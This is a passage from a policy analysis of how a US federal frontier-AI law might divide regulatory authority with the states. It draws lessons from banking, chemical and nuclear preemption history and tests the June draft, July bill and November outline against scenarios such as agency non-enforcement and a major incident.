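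Congress narrowed the OCC's power but left the agency in charge of it, under a test of how much interference is too much. A frontier AI law that required an official to decide whether a state rule was "more protective" would invite similar disputes.

### Chemicals under a weak federal law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict dangerous chemicals, but only if it proved an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, whose dangers were well known. The agency hardly used the power for the next 25 years.

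The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 generally preempted state rules only where the EPA had acted, so states remained largely free to regulate chemicals themselves. Since the 1980s California has required warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Washington and Maine passed laws about chemicals in children's products in 2008, and several states banned particular flame retardants.

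Chemical makers then had a reason to want a stronger federal regulator. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 amendments, recalled that manufacturers supported them largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Holland & Knight, *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations*, 2026). The amendments made it easier for the EPA to restrict chemicals and required it to review existing ones on a schedule. In exchange, they took away some of the states' power to add restrictions. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12.

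### The pause on new state rules

Under the 2016 law, a state's power to restrict a chemical depends on how far the EPA's review has gone. The table draws on the statute's text, Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act*, and Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption*.

| Stage | Can a state adopt a new restriction on the uses under review? |
|---|---|
| The EPA names the chemical a high priority | Yes, until the EPA publishes the scope of its review, up to six months later |
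| The review is under way | No, unless the state gets a waiver |
| The EPA misses its deadline for finishing | Yes |
| The EPA finds the uses safe | No, unless the state gets a waiver |
| The EPA finds a use unsafe and is writing a rule | Yes, for that use |
| The EPA's rule is final | No, unless the state gets a waiver |

Lawyers call the ban on new state rules while the EPA reviews a chemical "pause preemption". It gives a company some protection, but a slow agency cannot extend it indefinitely. The July AI bill does not tie preemption to the regulator's progress in this way.

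Preemption under the chemicals law is also narrow. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), it covers only the uses and risks that the EPA considered, and it never stops a state from requiring reports, monitoring or disclosure. The July bill would do nearly the reverse, because disclosure duties are among those it would take from the states. The chemicals law's approach is useful when the federal regulator is new, because states can keep collecting information and see whether the regulator is missing something.

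States can keep enforcing restrictions in effect before 22 April 2016, and they can take new action under laws in effect on 31 August 2003, according to J. J. Keller's *Preemption of state requirements and exemptions to preemption*. The 2003 date preserved California's warning law, including warnings about chemicals that the state adds to its list later. An AI statute could use the same approach to save SB 53 and California's later updates to it.

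The law has separate waivers for the pause and for permanent preemption. The EPA must grant a waiver from the pause if the state has sound scientific grounds for concern and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor break federal law. A state that acts early enough after the EPA begins to consider the chemical does not have to show scientific grounds. If the EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state can enforce its rule. Waivers from permanent preemption are harder to get, because the state must also show compelling local conditions and the EPA may still refuse. No state appears to have obtained either kind.

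### Ten years of the 2016 law

The EPA has struggled to keep up with its chemical risk analyses. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (May 2026) reported that the agency had missed a key deadline, which left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. More delays are likely. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), companies now have until 2027 to submit studies on five more chemicals that the EPA named as high priority in December 2024.

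Few states have written comparable rules for the chemicals affected by the missed deadline. They may lack the scientists, or they may not want to spend years on rules that a later EPA decision could displace. Returning authority to the states did little to replace the missing federal reviews. A frontier AI law with an automatic end to preemption could have the same problem if the states had let their own expertise decline while preemption was in force.

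In September 2025 the EPA proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately in its reviews, instead of reaching one conclusion about the whole chemical. Under the proposal, it could also leave some uses out, and states could still regulate those. But whenever the EPA formally found a particular use safe, it would block new state restrictions on that use, even if it found the chemical dangerous in other products. The EPA could therefore shift the boundary between federal and state power without any change to the statute's preemption clause.

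### Nuclear power and the purpose of a state law

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies build reactors under federal licences. In 1959 Congress added a section that left states free to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The courts took this to mean that radiation safety was a federal matter. Minnesota tried to limit a plant's radioactive releases more strictly than the federal government did, and lost in court in 1971.

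California got much further by giving an economic reason. In 1976 it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel. It argued that a plant might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for electricity from somewhere else. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), utilities argued that the real motive was fear of radiation. The Supreme Court accepted the economic explanation. It did not want to search for a hidden motive when legislators might have voted for many reasons, and it noted that a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds anyway.

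California could block the construction of nuclear reactors even though it could not set safety standards for them. It has not approved a new nuclear plant since its law on new reactors passed.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal rules required an evacuation plan for every nuclear plant. Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor supported the county. The federal regulator licensed the plant in 1989, but the owner had already agreed with the state to close it. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress could not have ordered local officials to cooperate.

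Courts can strike down a state law even when the state gives an economic reason for it. Vermont's legislature gave itself the power to block the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, and in 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the law. The judges concluded from the legislative record that the legislators were really worried about radiation.

The Supreme Court later made such challenges harder but did not rule them out. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine a large deposit challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining. It argued that the state's real concern was the radioactive waste from processing the ore, which federal law regulates. The state won six to three. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought judges should not look into the state's motives in such a case. Justice Ginsburg and two others relied on the narrower point that federal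 law does not regulate uranium mining on private land. No opinion had a majority, so a court could still examine motives when a state regulates an activity under federal control.

The July bill divides authority by the subject of a state rule, not its purpose, so California could not save an audit requirement by calling it an economic measure. But states could still try to reach the same result by regulating a different subject. For example, a state might require developers to insure against very large losses, and insurers might then demand the audits that the state could not require. A developer would probably argue that the insurance requirement obstructed the federal scheme.

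### Nuclear liability and agreement states

States also kept much of their power over injury claims. Karen Silkwood was contaminated at the Oklahoma plutonium plant where she worked. She died in a car crash soon afterwards, and her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee. A jury awarded compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law did not preempt the punitive award.

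The Court recognised that a $10 million penalty for unsafe conduct might influence safety as much as a regulation would. It allowed the award because Congress had assumed that people hurt by radiation could still sue under state law. That assumption showed in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident and arranged a fund to pay victims. The July bill has neither a fund nor a clear statement about lawsuits, so a court would have less evidence of whether Congress meant to allow such suits.

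The 1959 amendment also let states take over part of the federal job. A state can sign an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear facilities, to regulate many uses of radioactive material, such as treating cancer and inspecting welds. These agreements never cover power reactors. The governor must certify that the state has an adequate programme, and the NRC must agree that it is adequate and compatible with the federal one. The NRC then gives up its authority over those uses, though it keeps checking the state's work and can take the authority back.

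About forty states have signed agreements with the federal government, and they now supervise most of the country's licensed users of radioactive material. The states can charge licensees for this work, while the federal government still regulates the facilities that could cause the worst accidents.

Local inspection of radioactive material would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Thousands of hospitals and companies use radioactive material, so local inspectors are useful almost everywhere. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most states have none. California might have enough to inspect, but Idaho would have little reason to hire inspectors.

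### What the cases have in common

| | Banking | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | The OCC displaced most state mortgage rules for national banks | The EPA could restrict chemicals; states could act where it had not | Radiation safety was federal; economics and most liability stayed with the states |
| Who moved first | States, where federal lending law was thin | Congress, though states did more once the EPA stalled | The federal government |
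| Main strain | Risky lending and the 2008 crisis | An agency that could rarely act | State opposition to new plants |
| How long it lasted | 2004 to 2010 | 1976 to 2016 | 1959 to the present |
| Replacement | A narrower test, still in dispute | A stronger EPA and a staged form of preemption | None |

In banking and chemicals, states acted where the federal government was doing little, and companies then sought federal relief from the state rules. The OCC gave banks that relief quickly and put little in place of the state laws, and the arrangement lasted six years. The chemical industry had to accept a stronger federal regulator before it got relief. That arrangement has lasted ten years so far, despite the EPA's delays.

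Preemption can last with or without strong federal rules. In nuclear power, it has lasted alongside heavy federal regulation of reactors. Congress passed the 1978 airline statute while dismantling most federal control over fares and routes, yet the statute's bar on state rules is still in force after 48 years.

The cases also have other explanations. Congress might never have cut back the OCC's power without a worldwide financial crisis, which had many causes besides preemption. The nuclear division may have lasted partly because American companies ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the 1970s, so there was less to dispute. The 1976 chemicals law lasted forty years, though few people thought it worked, because Congress could not agree on a replacement. The fact that a division lasted is therefore weak evidence that it was a good one.

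Banking, chemicals and nuclear power are also not a random sample. They are well known because they produced lawsuits, a crisis or a major reform, while preemption clauses that caused no trouble get little study. To estimate how often such divisions fail, a researcher would need to list federal preemption statutes from many fields, including those that caused no trouble, and record what happened to each.

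The three cases show that preemption does not always end a dispute, as it did not for bank lending, and that returning power to the states does not always produce many new rules, as it did not for chemicals. They also show how a division might fail, such as when an agency misses its deadlines. They cannot establish how likely a division of authority over frontier AI is to fail in the same way.

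## Testing whether a frontier AI division would hold

Divisions of authority over banking, chemicals and nuclear power broke down or lasted for reasons that may not apply to frontier AI. Scholars have proposed more general theories of why such divisions last. A drafter can use those theories and some plausible future events to look for weak points in the June draft, the July bill and the November outline.

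### What would count as holding

A division is stable if neither level of government has both the motive and the means to overturn it soon after Congress makes it. Congress always has the legal power to repeal a statute, so it has the means only when it also has the votes. States can try to overturn the division by passing a law that tests the federal clause, suing, or looking for a way around the clause.

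Checking the result later requires deciding in advance what would count as failure. If a federal law passed on 1 March 2027, the division could reasonably be judged on 1 March 2031, after one presidential election and two elections for Congress. It would have failed if Congress had by then moved a major function, such as auditing, from one government to the other. It would also have failed if a state was openly enforcing a rule that the statute barred, or if an agency or court had reinterpreted the statute in a way that changed who was in charge. A higher penalty would not count as failure. Neither would a state law that a court quickly struck down, because the division would then have worked as written.

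A division of authority can hold without making anyone safer. If Congress barred state rules and federal officials did not enforce the federal ones, the arrangement might last for years because nobody outside the companies knew what was going wrong.

### Keeping two governments to a bargain

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast ask how a federation can survive when nobody outside it enforces its rules. A central government that is too strong can take over the states' powers, while one that is too weak cannot stop states from enjoying the benefits of the union without contributing. Fixing either problem tends to make the other worse. In their model, a federation can solve both if the central government can punish a state that shirks and the states can act together against a central government that overreaches. Acting together is hard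 because each state has to believe that the others see the same overreach. Clear constitutional limits help the states agree on when the central government has overreached.

In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the June draft. Its three-year freeze was easy to recognise as a loss of state power. The July bill's bar on "new substantive obligations" is much harder to interpret. If California thought it had lost SB 53 while Illinois thought it had kept its audit, the two would have trouble organising a joint response. De Figueiredo and Weingast's theory fits this case only loosely, though. They were explaining whether whole federations survive, with modern Russia as an example, and no state will leave the union over an AI law.

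Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) describes three ways to cheat on a federal bargain: the federal government can take over state powers, states can neglect their duties, and states can shift burdens onto one another. Courts, voters, political parties and the structure of government each catch only some of this cheating. Bednar argues that together they can still protect a federation if each catches cheating that the others miss.

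Multiple safeguards work best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a law has three safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together less than 1% of the time. If all three depend on the same official, they can fail together 20% of the time. The July bill has this weakness, because one Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, open the channel for incident reports, license the assessors and write the rules by which states opt in to enforcement.

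### Why companies ask for federal law

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, 1985) examines how air pollution became a federal subject in the 1960s, when national environmental groups were still weak. It concludes that carmakers and coal companies would have preferred no regulation, but came to prefer a federal law once states began to write their own. It attributes the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970 to competition between President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, who both wanted credit for cleaning the air and tried to outbid each other.

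J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2007) made a similar argument about climate change in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*. They expected state limits on greenhouse gases to lead companies that had fought federal rules to ask for them. Later events suggest that industry's wishes are not enough to secure federal rules. Carmakers got a single national programme in 2009 through a deal with the Obama administration, but a broader climate bill passed the House that year and died in the Senate.

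Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well, since OpenAI and other companies have asked for a federal law while states have been acting. The companies may also want a federal law because their models have become more dangerous, and the theory gives no way to tell the two motives apart. The 1970 episode should worry companies that expect a mild law in return for preemption. Crowell & Moring lists proposals from members of both chambers, including newly elected ones, and several go well beyond the July bill.

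### Floors, ceilings and the case for finality

William Buzbee's *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) argues that a federal floor lets states add protection if the federal rule turns out to be too weak. A ceiling, by contrast, makes the federal decision final, so a rule that lobbyists weakened or technology overtook stays in place until federal officials change it. This is a strong argument about frontier AI, where the technology changes quickly. But it concerns the quality of regulation more than its durability, because a bad ceiling gives people a motive to overturn it but not the means to do so.

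The opposite view is that a clear ceiling lasts longer because most state legislators stop proposing barred rules when they can expect to lose in court. Under a floor, states can keep adding rules, and each new one gives companies another reason to go back to Congress. The airline clause supports this view. The Supreme Court has interpreted it several times, but in 48 years the states have not won back control over fares.

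States have had little reason to keep fighting over airline fares, however, because fares can't cause a disaster that kills thousands of people. Challenging a floor is also harder than challenging a ceiling. A single state can test a ceiling by passing a law, whereas companies that want to turn a floor into a ceiling need the support of the House, usually 60 senators, and the president. A clear ceiling therefore seems likely to hold only while states have little to gain by defying it.

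### A small model of the state's choice

Suppose a state passes a law whenever the chance that courts uphold it, times the state's gain if they do, exceeds the cost of passing and defending it. All the numbers that follow are invented. The gain is 100 and the cost is 20.

If the federal clause is clear, the state law has a 10% chance of surviving and the state's expected gain is 10, so the state does not legislate. If the clause is vague, the chance is 40% and the expected gain is 40, so the state legislates. The state is indifferent when the chance is 20%, which gives an expected gain of 20.

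If a serious incident triples the gain to 300, the expected gain is 30 even under the clear clause, and the state legislates. To deter the state, the clause would have to cut the law's chance of survival below about 7%.

A state law also adds less if federal enforcement is good, so suppose the gain is then 30 instead of 100. The table gives the expected gain in each case, to compare with the cost of 20.

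| | Clear clause, before the incident | Vague clause, before the incident | Clear clause, after the incident | Vague clause, after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor federal enforcement | 10: no law | 40: law | 30: law | 120: law |
| Good federal enforcement | 3: no law | 12: no law | 9: no law | 36: law |

In ordinary times, good enforcement deters the state even if the clause is vague. After the incident, deterrence requires both good enforcement and a clear clause. Even then, the state would not be deterred if the incident multiplied the gain by seven instead of three.

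The model omits several things that make state laws more likely. Legislators can gain from a law even if courts later strike it down. If voters' approval is worth 15 whatever the courts do, the clear clause no longer deters legislators even before the incident, because 10 plus 15 exceeds 20. A second state could also borrow the first state's text and legal arguments. If that lowered its cost to 8, it would legislate for an expected gain of 10.

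The model also holds the courts' attitude fixed, although a judge might read a clause more narrowly after a disaster. It leaves out how companies and Congress would respond. It also predicts only whether states will challenge a ceiling, not whether they will succeed, so a ceiling can face constant challenges and still hold if nine out of ten state laws fail in court.

### Five events and three texts

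The table shows who would probably act first after five kinds of event if Congress had enacted each text on 1 March 2027. It assumes that the November outline matches the July bill except for the changes the press has described.

| Event | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model below the threshold | Congress, by amending the law | States, by regulating smaller models | States, by regulating smaller models |
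| AI systems that build their successors | The federal regulator, or Congress if its powers fall short | The Under Secretary, by adding to framework rules; states, by restricting the practice | States, by adding to the new federal duties |
| A federal agency that does not enforce | States, by waiting for the freeze to end in 2030 | State attorneys general, if they can opt in | States, by enforcing their own stricter laws |
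| A major incident | States, by using general law and testing the freeze | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order; then states, by testing the clause | The Secretary, by emergency order; then states, by passing stricter laws |
| A change of party | Congress, by refusing to renew the freeze | A new president, through appointments | A new president, through appointments; companies, by seeking a ceiling |

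### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose that in 2028 Cedar, the invented company that keeps its models small, distils a model that can plan attacks on water systems. Cedar has never trained a frontier model, so it would have no duties under the July bill, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold.

The July bill's emergency power would not help much either. It applies to frontier models, and if the Secretary had already suspended one, the order would also cover models derived from it, including later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so Cedar could continue if it had copied the model's abilities independently. The Commerce Department might still use export controls against Cedar, as it did against Anthropic in June, because the bill closes off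 other federal powers only for frontier models.

States would have more room to act. California could require Cedar to publish a safety framework, but perhaps not to report incidents, because only the incident-reporting part of the preemption clause seems to cover smaller models. Under the November outline, a state incident-reporting rule should also survive preemption.

The June draft does worst here because its freeze covered the development of models of any size. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office named two California laws the freeze would affect, AB 2013 on training data and parts of SB 942 on watermarking AI content. Neither is a frontier safety law. A state worried about Cedar would have to wait until 2030 or persuade Congress to act.

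### AI systems that build their successors

Members of Congress already disagree about what to do if AI systems design more capable ones with little human involvement. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Maria Cantwell would have developers report unsafe cases. Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can do this until federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. States could take any of these positions too.

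Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could respond without a new law by adding self-improvement to the topics that safety frameworks must cover, because the bill's list is only a minimum. The Under Secretary could also order a very large developer to undergo a special assessment after a significant change in risk. But the assessor would still have to apply the bill's definition of catastrophe. If AI systems did so much of a company's research that its staff no longer understood the results, the assessor would have to connect that to a single foreseeable incident of catastrophic size.

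A state might think the Under Secretary too relaxed. The bill would probably stop it from assessing catastrophic risk by asking developers how they use AI to build AI. A law that banned the practice would fall outside the three preempted subjects, though developers would challenge it as an obstacle to the federal scheme. Companies would surely prefer answering questions to stopping research, but the clause could push states towards a ban.

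The November outline handles this better because a state could add to the new federal disclosures and audits for self-improvement. People would still disagree about the danger, but a state could act on its own view without first persuading the federal government.

### A federal agency that does not enforce

An Under Secretary who disliked the July bill could block part of it by licensing no assessors, because very large developers would not need an assessment until the first assessor was licensed. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety in the models the applicant would assess. An official could in good faith doubt that any plan meets that standard and reject every applicant. A court can order an agency to meet a deadline for writing rules, but it would be reluctant to order the agency to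 license a particular assessor.

The duties to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor do not depend on a licence. A state attorney general who had opted in could enforce them. The most important step would therefore be to get the opt-in working before the agency lost interest.

The June draft would limit the damage to three years, since states could wait for the freeze to end. The November outline would leave stricter state laws in force, but it compares laws by what they require, apparently without regard to enforcement. A shorter federal reporting deadline could therefore displace California's, even if Commerce never enforced the federal deadline and California always enforced its own.

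### A major incident

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down hospitals in several states, and 200 people die. Under the July bill, the Secretary could suspend the AI model the same day. State legislatures would then act, and the numerical model, which uses invented numbers, suggests that a clear preemption clause might not stop them. Even without such an attack, public support for regulation was high. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that government had done too little to regulate AI.

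At first, a state's attorney general could sue under existing negligence, nuisance or consumer protection law. Legislators who wanted to be seen to act would probably still pass a new law, and a court might take a year or more to decide whether federal law preempted it.

Congress would also come under pressure. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. Its leaders, who come from both parties, might first seek tougher federal duties. Some members of Congress would instead want to make companies pay. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan.

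Under a federal floor, states could tighten their laws without a fight over preemption until companies facing several new state laws asked Congress for a ceiling. The Hugging Face intrusion is a weak test of this because nobody died. It has led to hearings and proposals but no federal frontier AI law.

### A change of party

The July bill's bipartisan support could help it survive a change in party control. In June, its two main authors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reports that in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

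Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and sixteen days later Trahan proposed changing the ceiling to a floor. The election was probably not the only reason, since advocacy groups had been criticizing the ceiling for months. But it meant that from January a bill could pass the House without Republican votes.

Even if every Democrat supported her bill, Trahan would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* (2026) reports that Trump vowed on election day to veto Democratic legislation. He had sounded more flexible a day earlier, when he said in an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) that "I'll become Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals."

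A veto would leave present law in place, which lets states regulate. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, so more states could copy California. That gives the White House a reason to bargain, because only Congress can provide the preemption it wants. Democrats can wait, although they would go without federal testing and emergency powers in the meantime.

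The contents of a deal are unclear because the White House opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill in which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tries to win votes for preemption by combining it with protections for children and creators. Congress could also attach a frontier provision to a bill that both sides need. NPR notes that they will have to cooperate on the 12 annual spending bills.

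If Trump signed a version of the July bill in 2027, his veto power would make it hard for a Democratic Congress to turn the law's ceiling into a floor before January 2029. The law would look stable until then, but mostly because of who was president.

After 2029 a new president could change the division without Congress by choosing a Secretary who would appoint a stricter or more lenient Under Secretary. State elections would matter too, because the Democrats who won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November might be keener than their predecessors to enforce federal AI duties.

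### Remedies and their costs

Four additions to a federal law could make it easier to correct.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for preemption | The risks or the politics have changed | Companies cannot plan beyond it |
| Automatic return of power to the states | The federal agency fails to act | Companies may have to switch back to state rules at short notice |
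| Scheduled review of definitions | Dangerous models or new harms fall outside the law | Lobbyists get a fresh chance at every review |
| Preemption limited to what federal law regulates | Congress left something out | States can still differ on everything else |

Temporary federal limits on state law often outlast their expiry dates. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from taxing internet access, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it barred state rules on several aspects of credit reporting until 2004, and shortly before the deadline it made that ban permanent too. Consumers got something in return for the permanent credit reporting ban, including a free credit report every year. An expiry date can therefore force a new bargain, but states should not assume that a three-year freeze will end on time.

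An automatic return of power works best with a trigger that nobody can dispute. For example, Congress could provide that state reporting duties resume the next day if the Under Secretary has not opened a federal reporting channel within 180 days. It is harder to write a trigger for an agency that opens the channel and then ignores the reports. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the GAO's head cannot exercise executive power, which may prevent Congress from having the GAO decide whether enforcement has lapsed. A court could decide instead, but more slowly.

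The same principle can apply at the start of a law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a markup of OpenAI's blueprint, and the markup warns against preempting state laws before the necessary tests and assessors exist. But the automatic return of power to states would be useful only if they kept trained staff for work they might never do again, and the experience with chemicals suggests that many would not.

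Scheduled reviews would help only if they could widen the law as well as narrow it, which the July bill's threshold reviews could not. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower a threshold after publishing evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. Start-ups would then be less sure whether the law would cover them in two years.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) claims that the July bill's clause already "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", but the bar on state licences has no federal counterpart. A true match would help with the first four events in the table, because states could act wherever federal law did not. But it would disappoint companies that want one national standard, and Trump would be less likely to sign the bill.

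No remedy fully protects a division of authority from a change in the party in power. Returning power to the states automatically on a set date comes closest, because a hostile official could not keep the states out by doing nothing.

### Signs that a division is failing

Missed deadlines would probably be the first sign that the division was failing. If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have to issue its rules on frameworks and assessors, and set up its reporting channel, by 28 August. The GAO's first yearly report on the market for licensed assessors would be due by March 2028. If the GAO found no licensed assessors, the federal system would be missing a central part.

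The next thing to check would be the incident count in the Under Secretary's first yearly summary, which would be due on 1 January 2028. If companies had publicly admitted to more incidents than appeared in the summary, either they would be under-reporting or the definition of an incident would be too narrow. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, and more worrying if Commerce had also brought no enforcement cases.

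It would also be a bad sign if several states passed laws that indirectly regulated a barred subject, such as insurance requirements or purchasing conditions that in effect demanded an audit. A single lawsuit over such a law would be normal, but conflicting rulings from federal appeals courts would be more serious, because developers would then have different duties in different parts of the country.

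In Washington, the clearest sign that the division was failing would be a new administration reversing its predecessor's interpretation of the same statute, as the EPA did three times with California's waiver. If federal law set a floor that states could exceed, the equivalent sign would be large developers asking Congress for a ceiling on state rules soon after accepting the floor.
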